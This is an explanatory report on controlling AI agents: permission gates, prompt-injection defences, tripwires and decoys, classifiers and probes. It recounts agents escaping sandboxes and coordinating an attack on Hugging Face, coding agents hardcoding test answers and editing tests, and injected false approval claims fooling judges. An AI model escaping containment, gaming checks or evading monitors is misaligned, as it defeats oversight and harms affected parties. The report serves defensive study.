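1. Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
2. Never transfer more than a cap *c* to any one recipient in a day.
3. After the user revokes access, send nothing more.

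To enforce the cap, the gate tracks how much the assistant has sent each recipient that day. If the assistant has already sent a recipient *s* and proposes to send *v* more, the gate allows the transfer only if *s* + *v* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the daily cap. With a cap of $500 and $450 already sent, the gate allows a transfer of $50 but blocks one of $60. For the revocation rule, the gate needs to store only whether the user has revoked access.

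Ray proves that a gate can enforce a policy with no misses and no false blocks exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate can determine from its records whether the actions so far, plus the proposed one, still comply. The theorem assumes that every fact the gate consults is correct. For the spending cap, this includes the date, which must come from a clock that the agent can't influence.

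Even a perfectly enforced cap will allow a theft of $500, because the gate doesn't check for fraud. With 20 approved recipients, up to $10,000 could be lost in a day. If the assistant can pay anyone, a cap per recipient doesn't limit the total loss, because an attacker can split the money among many accounts. A cap on the daily total would limit how much could be lost each day.

Rules can also become too complicated to analyse. Ray shows that if a policy can use two counters that go down as well as up, and can test whether they are at zero, then no program can decide in every case whether the policy will ever block anything. A program can always decide this if the counters only go up and the rules compare them only with fixed numbers. Such rules are enough for daily caps and revocation, so an operator who stays within these limits loses little and can check the rules for mistakes before using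 them.

### Where a judge has to decide

Checking a recipient against the approved list is exact, but enforcing the policy on personal data requires a judge to decide whether an email contains any, and that judge will sometimes be wrong. A stricter judge misses fewer dangerous emails but blocks more harmless ones.

Ray applies a standard result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to this trade-off. For any given information about a proposed action and any miss rate the operator will accept, there is a minimum false-positive rate that no rule, judge or combination of judges using only that information can beat. More information can lower this minimum. The result assumes a single decision and that the gate does not affect what it is shown.

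When a simple rule and a classifier use the same information, the same limit applies to how well they can perform, so the rule can outperform the classifier only by coming closer to that limit. The rule can do much better if it uses information the classifier doesn't have, such as where the data came from.

An operator also needs labelled cases to estimate where a judge makes errors. Ray uses conformal calibration, which sets the judge's threshold from examples of dangerous actions. This guarantees a maximum miss rate on average, provided that future dangerous actions resemble the examples. Because the method allows for the next case being a miss, it can't certify a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) with *n* dangerous examples.

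Ray tested 23 judges on 97 harmless instructions and 35 dangerous ones, calibrating on half of them at a time. Each calibration used at most 18 dangerous examples, so the lowest miss rate the method could certify was about 5.3%. When Ray set a target of 5%, every judge had to block everything. At a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the dangerous instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

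The shortage of dangerous examples is worse over a long task. The simplest way to keep the chance of any unsafe action in 10 steps below 5% is to certify a miss rate of 0.5% per step, which takes at least 199 dangerous examples. Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping would be enough to certify 1.9% at best, whereas the spending cap needs no examples.

Ray's last main theorem covers attackers who change what the judge reads without changing the action itself. Suppose the operator has calibrated the judge so that the chance of an unsafe action over *H* steps is at most *δ*, and the attacker's changes can raise the miss rate by at most *η* per step, which Ray calls the robustness margin. The chance of an unsafe action is then at most

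*δ* + *Hη*.

With *δ* = 5%, *H* = 10 and *η* = 0.2 percentage points, the bound rises from 5% to 7%. The operator can bring it back to 5% by calibrating to a stricter 0.3% per step, but this blocks more harmless actions. If *η* is 0.5 points or more, the per-step rate would have to be zero or less. Real values of *η* seem to be far larger. When Ray inserted a short false claim of prior approval into the text, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 points at the threshold he tested. Increases that large push the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

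The same insertion would have no effect on the spending cap, which reads only the recipient, the amount and the date.

Blocking can also change what an agent does next, which these limits on single decisions don't account for. Ray ran a small agent on 949 attacked tasks with and without a judge gating its calls. The judge cut successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. A test on recorded actions can't reveal attacks that succeed only with the gate.

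### Security and lost work in tested systems

Several research systems now fix an agent's permissions in code. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Nikolaou and colleagues describe how it works:

1. One language model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. It never sees untrusted text.
2. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts what the plan needs, such as an email address. It can't use any tools.
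3. CaMeL labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a handwritten function checks those labels and allows or denies the call.

An injection in a web page can therefore change a value, such as the address the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan. The labels are meant to stop the altered value from reaching a sensitive tool.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) built a successor, RANDORI, and compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Their programming language tracks labels automatically, and they used a proof checker to prove that it does so correctly. The table shows their results with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, along with the published results for Progent and CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. CaMeL's published figures and the figures for tasks solved with Progent come from Singh and Srinivasa.

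| System | Successful attacks, checks off | Successful attacks, checks on | Harmless tasks solved, checks off | Harmless tasks solved, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, all tasks | 39.9% | 1.0% | 79.4% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL, all tasks | – | – | 84% | 77% |
| CaMeL, banking | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| RANDORI, banking | – | 2 of 432 | – | 75% |

(For CaMeL's banking results, "off" means without the label checks in step 4. The two models were still separate. The counts cover only the runs that finished.)

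Progent also cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules stopped these attacks too. During attacks, agents solved 61.3% of their tasks with Progent and 54.0% without it, because the attacker's instructions diverted them less when they used Progent.

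Those results are for a user who approves every request to widen the list. When a person reviewed the requests properly, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Progent's baseline also uses a fairly old model, GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any defence, and 0.5% succeeded with Progent.

CaMeL's effect on scores is harder to estimate. Scores fell 7 points in its own published evaluation and about 29 in the banking rerun. The rerun had only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are around 25 points, but the drop is probably real because a second model's score also fell to 37.5%. Some banking tasks require the agent to act on untrusted text, for example by paying a bill described in a file. A policy against acting on untrusted text has to block these tasks, however well the rest of the system works.

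AgentDojo's Slack tasks show a similar pattern. Garby and colleagues report that the system from *Language-Based Agent Control* solved 15 of 21 tasks without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL solved 7. Some other designs seem to reduce performance less. Palumbo and colleagues report that FORGE matched the security of label-based systems while completing substantially more tasks. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write its actions in a programming language whose compiler rejects any code that could leak protected data. They found no significant loss in performance.

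RANDORI permits exceptions so that the agent can solve more tasks. The first model, which writes the plan, can declare that the agent may trust a particular piece of outside data, but it must do so before seeing any outside data. Without these exceptions, the share of tasks solved fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

The exceptions also explain the only attacks that succeeded, in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. Both runs involved the same task, in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The plan had declared the file trustworthy, as the task required, so every check passed. To stop this attack while still allowing the task, something would have to judge whether the payment looked suspicious.

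About two-thirds of the banking attacks would have failed even without label checks, because they needed a tool call that the plan would never contain, such as a transfer during a task that only summarises transactions. Much of these systems' security comes from fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted.

A check can also fail when its policy is sound but the information it relies on is wrong. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL sometimes gave data the wrong labels. If a program changes a variable only when an account balance is low, the variable's value reveals something about the balance even when it stays the same. CaMeL labelled the variable as secret only if the change happened. In another case, CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted after it was inserted into a longer text.

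### Why these rules do well

These systems all check effects, such as which tool runs, with which recipient and which data, and they block whatever there is no reason to permit. Estimating less from data explains little of their success. Progent's rules come from a language model, which uses what it learned in training to work out what a task requires, and RANDORI's plans and exceptions also come from a language model.

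Shi and colleagues' comparisons support this. They tested three trained detectors that check incoming text for signs of an injection and let the rest through. All three had high rates of both misses and false alarms on AgentDojo. Another defence used a language model to choose the tools for each task in advance and removed all the others. Like Progent, it blocked by default, but it didn't restrict how the agent used the remaining tools. It let through more attacks than Progent and the agent completed fewer tasks, so an allowlist needs to restrict how the agent uses its tools as well as which tools it has.

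Blocking by default matters as much as checking effects. StepShield's constraint monitor also checked the agent's actions against fixed rules, but it allowed anything the rules did not cover, and it missed most of the rogue runs.

Repeatability has a more limited benefit. Progent's solver gives the same answer however persuasive an email is, so an attacker can't use the email's wording to make it treat a wider list as a narrower one. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) reports a similar benefit from fixing a policy before the agent reads any untrusted text. No attack succeeded, even when the attacker knew about the defence and kept adapting, but someone had to supply correct policies in advance.

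### When the isolation did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents worked in sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet. Most were also supposed to be isolated from one another. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access. The agents found ways to leave messages for each other on this service and to make it send requests to the internet.

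The independent evaluator METR investigated on OpenAI's premises and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). As METR understands it, the package service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate.

Nominally, this was default-deny with one permitted destination. But the agents could do much more through that destination than fetch packages, and nothing checked what they did there, so the first condition for a guarantee failed. Singh and Srinivasa's experiment had a similar weakness on a small scale, because a program with wider access than the agent carried out the agent's requests. An allowlist can block an unlisted action without a model of the attack. But to be sure that there is no way around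 the list, its operator has to know everything that the permitted services can be made to do, including through undiscovered flaws. Agents that are good at finding such flaws make this much harder.

OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes, further restricted internet access, and increased its spending on monitoring the agents' reasoning. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The test had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that those products' guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe.

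Warnings preceded the break-in. An internal team noticed forbidden internet access in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

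## Tripwires and decoys

A denylist entry such as `curl` matches plenty of honest work, so its alarms may be weak evidence of danger. A tripwire alarm is much stronger evidence, because the operator picks an event with no honest cause, or creates one by leaving a fake password where only a snooping agent would find it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "tripwire" to mean a test, possibly hidden from the AI system, that shuts the system down at signs of dangerous activity.

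In the terms used in research on simple rules, a tripwire is a cue with very high validity that rarely applies. The take-the-best heuristic searches past cases for good cues, but an operator can create one by planting a fake password, which changes the environment so that a one-line rule works.

Operators can plant decoy passwords, access keys, or documents, or add fake tools to an agent's list. The monitor then only has to look for one exact name or string. Other tripwires guard real files that the agent should leave alone, such as the tests that grade its code or the log of its actions. Tripwires can also detect contact with an address that nobody should use. For example, in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of very long programming tasks, an agent building a copy of an online service can have its score reduced to zero for calling the real service.

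### What an alarm is worth

Suppose agents touch a wire in 20% of dangerous runs and 0.01% of harmless ones. The ratio of these two rates, 0.20/0.0001 = 2,000, is the likelihood ratio, and an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by it:

odds after the alarm = odds before × 2,000

If one run in 1,000 is dangerous, an alarm raises the odds that a run is dangerous from 1:999 to about 2:1, so 67% of alarms are correct. If one run in 10,000 is dangerous, 17% of alarms are correct. At its published error rates, an alarm from Anthropic's judge multiplies the odds by about 208, so if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only 17% of its alarms would be correct.

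But the tripwire misses 80% of dangerous runs, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a run is safe. It multiplies the odds of danger by 0.8/0.9999, or about 0.8, which lowers a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,250.

Adding tripwires helps if they catch different runs. Five independent tripwires like this one would catch 67% of dangerous runs, and an alert from any of them would still multiply the odds that a run is dangerous by more than 1,300. Five fake passwords are not independent, though, because an agent that never looks for passwords won't trigger any of them.

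The factor of 2,000 also depends on the false-alarm rate of 0.01%, which is hard to establish. If that were the true rate, 30,000 harmless runs would produce no alarm about 5% of the time. An operator therefore needs roughly 30,000 harmless runs without an alarm to be confident that the rate is no higher, though most of an operator's runs are harmless.

### Decoys against human intruders

For *Evaluation of Deception-Based Web Attacks Detection*, Han, Kheir and Balzarotti added fake form fields, cookies, accounts and pages to a company website. None of the site's 258 users set off a false alarm in seven months. Most of the decoys were in the pages' underlying code, where ordinary users would not look.

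The researchers then put similar traps into a hacking contest with 150 participants. Of the 25 who exploited a real weakness, 16 (64%) also touched a trap, and 14 of those 16 did so before their first successful exploit. Contestants had no reason to be stealthy, so a careful intruder might well have touched fewer traps.

Decoys in plain sight cause more false alarms. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) had 52 students plant fake documents, such as tax forms and medical records, on their own computers. Another 40 people played intruders looking for profitable information on a lab computer with the same range of decoys.

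| Decoys planted | Accidental openings by 13 owners in about a week | Openings by 10 intruders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 56 |
| 20 | 6 | 71 |
| 30 | 9 | 90 |
| 40 | 24 | 96 |

Every intruder opened at least one decoy within ten minutes, even when there were only ten decoys. Increasing the number of decoys from 10 to 40 multiplied accidental openings by 12 but intruders' openings by only 1.7. The extra decoys did speed up detection, from an average of 3.6 minutes with ten decoys to under two minutes with more.

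Ben Salem attributes some of the accidental openings to media players that scanned the music folder. The owner knew which files were fake, but the players could not distinguish them from real ones. An AI agent asked to tidy a folder could open decoys for much the same reason.

Fake records can also reveal misuse of a database. *WiP* (2024) describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers who could earn a larger commission by improperly sending customers to a private lender. When 20% of the loan requests were fake, the researchers detected all of the improper referrals. The more records someone misuses, the more likely they are to be caught. Someone who takes ten records at random from a list that is one-fifth fake has an 11% chance of avoiding every fake.

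### Decoys for AI agents

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gave agents three fake tools, with names such as `exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server`, and five fake credentials. It also added an allowlist of approved recipients and addresses. On AgentDojo tasks with planted instructions, the whole system flagged 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. It raised no alarms in 485 harmless runs, which puts the false-positive rate below about 0.79%.

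The allowlist contributed most to this result, firing 120 times on that model compared with 15 times for the fake tools. The fake credentials never fired in the standard tests because the agents had no reason to browse the files that held them. A decoy can produce no false alarms simply because no agent encounters it.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) shows how much it matters where decoys are placed. Ghifiardi built the test around a mock service with a debugging page that leaked a real access key, and put decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a fake key. An attacking agent ignored the decoys in both sessions, took the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also found a working token, so it might have ignored a decoy too.

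Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another small model, 20 in each of three setups:

| Debugging page | Sessions with records exported | Sessions with the attacker cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Offers a fake key | 0 | 19 |

Closing the leak prevented the theft with or without a decoy. The fake key added an alarm that identified the attacker, so the server could block that client and keep serving the others. In a separate test on Google's cloud, the server refused the attacker's next export within about 0.3 seconds after the attacker logged in to a decoy, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

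However, a legitimate agent can also use a decoy. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, used the fake key it found there instead, and was blocked. In another trial, a legitimate agent saw the fake key and did not use it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) credits its fake tools with 100% precision because "no benign query path leads to these tool names". Ghifiardi's decoy was a key instead of a tool, and the confused agent ran on a small model, but the 100% figure still depends on an assumption about how agents behave, which an operator has to test. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as the 15-minute block in these trials.

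### Catching cheats on coding tasks

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared a tripwire directly with judges. They gave coding agents 154 hard contest problems, together with a file of test cases and the script that runs them. The agents could edit both. The researchers looked for cheating in three ways:

- **Edit check**: flag any change to the test files, including deletion.
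- **Held-out tests**: hide 30% of the test cases (ten at most) from the agent, and flag any solution that passes the visible cases but fails a hidden one.
- **Judge**: ask a language model whether the submitted solution really solves the problem.

Three commercial agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, produced 14 confirmed cheats. In 13 of these, the agent hardcoded answers to the test cases or had its program read them from the test file. In the other, Gemini edited the test script. The edit check caught only that one. It also fired five times when Gemini deleted the script after its solution had passed, apparently to clean up.

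Only one alarm in six was correct. Deletions with a harmless cause triggered the other five. Exempting deletions would remove those five alarms, but the monitor would then also miss an agent that deleted tests it couldn't pass.

Held-out tests did better. They flagged 14 solutions, of which seven were cheats, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest mistakes or slow programs. They missed the other seven cheats, some of which had failed the visible tests as well.

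GPT-5 was a better judge than either simple check. On problems with sound tests, it wrongly flagged one solution as a cheat and had no known misses. On nine problems whose tests reject some correct answers, it wrongly flagged two solutions and missed two cheats, though most of these cases were debatable. The sample contained only 12 cheats, and people did not review every solution that all the methods had passed, so the true miss rate could be higher.

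The judge read only the problem and the submitted solution, so it could not see an edit to the test script. A tripwire on that file would catch such an edit, even if it caught little else.

Later projects mostly use simple checks to supply evidence to a judge. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs in which agents had passed a task. A fixed scan marks any use of outside hosts, grading files or git history, the record of a project's earlier and later versions, which sometimes contains the answer. Programmers routinely consult git history for innocent reasons, so its use can't serve as a tripwire. Language-model judges therefore read every run, whatever the scan finds. They matched the human verdict on all 31 runs where two reviewers had agreed. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) also runs pattern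 checks first and tells the judge to expect most candidates to be false positives.

A cleaner approach is to plant opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds known shortcuts to a task, such as a hidden solution file, and uses code to record whether the agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line work. The check is exact for the planted shortcuts but can't detect others.

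The number of cheats such a tripwire catches depends heavily on the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 21% to 76%, according to two judges. Behaviour can also change between versions of one model, so a tripwire that catches most of one version's cheats may catch almost none of the next version's. Luo and colleagues found cheating in 73% of the tasks that Claude Fable 5 passed on one benchmark, and in 11% of those that Fable 5.1 passed. Most of the drop came from less copying from git history, though different access settings may have contributed.

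An agent can also reach the same information by another route. In one task, Luo and colleagues' repair stopped an agent from reading a protected test through git history. A readable copy remained elsewhere on the machine, and the agent found it in one of seven new attempts. An alarm that covered only git history would not have fired.

### When the agent recognises the decoy

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that attacking agents can sometimes recognise decoys and avoid them. Han and colleagues point out that having many decoys can reveal that the system contains traps, so adding more may make this problem worse.

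When agents learn to recognize a tripwire, recall suffers much more than the value of an alarm. If recognition cuts the share of dangerous runs that touch the wire from 20% to 2%, while harmless runs touch it as rarely as before, the wire misses 98% of dangerous runs. An alarm still multiplies the odds of danger by 200. More capable agents are presumably better at spotting decoys, so tests on small models probably overstate how many dangerous runs a wire would catch. However, agents don't always avoid the decoys they recognize. In Rassul and Rashid's tests, some agents called a fake tool even when the attacker's text had warned them that it was a trap.

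Operators usually keep decoys secret for this reason. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports on trials by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which plans to deploy two million planted tokens and similar decoys. The centre found that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their decoys, but it also found that intruders become less confident when they know about decoys.

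Telling AI agents that they are monitored can also change what they do. In *Truthgate*, a notice that an AI reviewer would read the whole session cut the number of cheats by Anthropic's Sonnet model from 22 to 8 on the same 60 impossible tasks. The notice described a reviewer, not a decoy, so announcing decoys might have a smaller effect. Announcing them would also make it harder to learn how the agent behaves when it doesn't expect to be watched.

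## Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A tripwire works only if the operator can specify the triggering event in advance, and most harmful chat answers contain no such event. Instructions for making a poison, for example, can be worded in many different ways, so developers mostly use learned monitors for these cases.

### How developers build them

A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples. Real harmful examples are scarce, so developers often generate synthetic ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic does this. People write a "constitution", a plain-English list of what is allowed and what isn't, and language models turn it into training examples. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, one rule is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework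 but not with making certain banned chemicals. Developers can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating more data.

Several companies publish classifiers of this kind for others to use, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. These are called guard models.

A language-model judge needs only instructions, such as the policy in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* to flag requests for help with violence but pass questions about the history of terrorism. Such judges usually answer with a single word, so the operator has no threshold to adjust. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also greatly change the rates of both misses and false positives. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tried four wordings on a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model. Depending on the wording, it caught between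 11% and 93% of the instructions that attackers had planted in documents, with false-positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one data set.

A linear probe uses the internal workings of the monitored model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

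*p* = *σ*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is logistic regression with activations as the cues.

Probes need very little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. But a company that rents a closed model usually can't see its activations, so it can't train a probe on them.

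Training a probe to score an answer while the model is still writing it raises a further problem. Two training conversations may open with the same harmless sentences, after which only one turns harmful. The label covers the whole conversation, so ordinary training would push the probe to give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score *z*ₜ at each position *t*, then weight the error at that position by

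exp(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ exp(*z*ₛ).

Positions that look harmless get almost no weight, so the probe incurs little penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty.

### What they can read, and what they ignore

The context that helps a judge with commands also helps with text. An answer in code words looks innocent until a monitor reads it alongside the prompt that set up the code. A judge can also take into account who gave an instruction. Ray built 123 pairs in which the proposed action and the instruction were identical, and the only difference was whether the instruction came from the user or from the output of a tool. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher danger score in 97% of pairs. One with 3 billion managed 56%, and one with half a billion did no better than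 chance. (A rule that tracks provenance could also tell these pairs apart, provided that its records are right.)

Activations sometimes contain evidence that a guard model's verdict doesn't reflect. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compared pairs of agent runs with identical messages and final actions. In one run of each pair, the description of the tool the agent called was missing some information, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models scored the unsafe run higher no more often than chance. But a simple direction in the guards' activations ordered up to 94% of the pairs correctly, and a direction in ordinary language models' activations ordered up to 98% correctly. The signal almost disappeared when the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, so the direction wasn't just detecting a shorter description.

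Learned monitors can also ignore the rules an operator gives them. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studied monitors that check cases against written regulations. Suppose a rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days and the company has kept it for 400. Monitors flagged such a case both with the rule in place and after the researchers deleted it or replaced it with an unrelated one.

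Some of those guards have no input for a rule, so this is expected. The result is more worrying for a guard designed to follow custom policies. It named the relevant clause correctly 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. In a test where neither the rule nor the scenario alone gave away the answer, step-by-step reasoning found it, but none of the fast detectors did.

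Unlike a fixed rule, a fast guard may fail to apply a local fact that an operator adds to its instructions, such as what the `staging-2` volume really holds.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another Claude's answer. Anthropic reported that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public contest found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the harmful questions in a domain.

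Later testing showed that using separate classifiers for prompts and answers can miss some harmful exchanges, which are recognisable only when the two are read together. Attacks that got past the classifiers often made Claude less useful to the attacker, by widely varying amounts. One attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

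Cunningham and colleagues then developed three successors:

- The exchange classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.
- The two-stage system screens everything with a cheaper classifier and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one.
- The production system uses a probe for the screening. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores.

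To test them, Anthropic paid people to look for ways to get answers to eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
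|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is enormous. Anthropic puts the production system's overhead at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the production system were as vulnerable as the 2025 design, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 independent attempts. If it were as vulnerable as the exchange classifier, the chance would be about half. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the 2025 design's rate, so the new approach is probably better. But the systems guarded different Claude models, and the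 bounties and questions also changed.

Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt 2025 design in the table, and the production system refused slightly more traffic than the other two new systems. The 0.05% figure comes from running the production system in the background for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. The probe passed 5.5% of that traffic to the classifier.

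Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that the system resists casual attackers, but weaker evidence that it resists experts. Paid testers had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Specialists outside the bounty programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

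The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did. The researchers set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of a general collection of chats, so scientists would have seen a higher refusal rate than that.

### Guard models on unfamiliar data

Published accuracy figures for guard models often come from tests on public prompts, some of which the models may have seen in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research,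 which likely made them harder to classify. Granite also sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

Fomin ran a cleaner test, training probes on all but one of 18 data sets, which hold 105,000 prompts in total, and testing them on the one left out. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe's AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same data sets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when they came from a data set left out of training. For probes on three other models, AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

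The probes had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Eleven of the data sets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a prompt's source was enough to predict its label. A second classifier could identify a prompt's data set from the same activations 89% of the time. Source recognition can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on data sets containing both kinds of prompt. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and the best recovered 0.7 points.

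With an AUC of 0.912, the probe still ranks most prompts correctly, but the threshold can fail much more badly than the ranking. In Fomin's tests, the probe flagged 0.8% of ordinary office emails from the energy company Enron when it had trained on other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it hadn't. In Sadhu and colleagues' tests, thresholds carried over from one type of data to another led to false-positive rates of 77% to 94%. An operator who installs a ready-made classifier therefore needs some labelled local cases to set the threshold, and most operators lack dangerous ones.

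Real traffic changes quickly as well. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) follows a guard model that the company Sangfor deployed on March 30, 2026, after training it on about 200,000 records. In the next three months of traffic, its developers found six kinds of threat that were getting past it. Three were new disguises, and three were subjects the guard had never covered, such as help with gambling. The developers retrained it for each one.

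### From harmful text to harmful actions

Moving a guard model from chat to agents is a much bigger change. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on single tool calls from three sets of agent runs. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. In the other two, ASB and AgentDojo, the danger comes largely from instructions planted by an attacker. The last column is calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

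| Monitor | Recall, AgentHarm | Recall, ASB | Recall, AgentDojo | False-positive rate, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 81% | 15% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 85% | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 96% | 60% | 100% | 62% |
| TS-Guard, trained on agent runs | 97% | 94% | 89% | 7% |

Llama Guard works well when the user's words are harmful, which is what Meta trained it to detect. Fomin found the same difference in text, where Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests but only 27% of instructions hidden in documents. GPT-4o had perfect recall on AgentDojo, but this is of little use because it also flagged most of the harmless calls.

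TS-Guard is Mou and colleagues' own model. Its training data included other parts of ASB but nothing from AgentDojo, so its result on AgentDojo suggests that training on agent runs carries over to new kinds of runs. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports a similar gain on records of agents operating a computer. Ready-made guards caught 20% to 29% of the unsafe runs, while guards trained on such records caught 82% to 92%. One of the trained guards also caught 95% of the unsafe runs in a benchmark with a different format.

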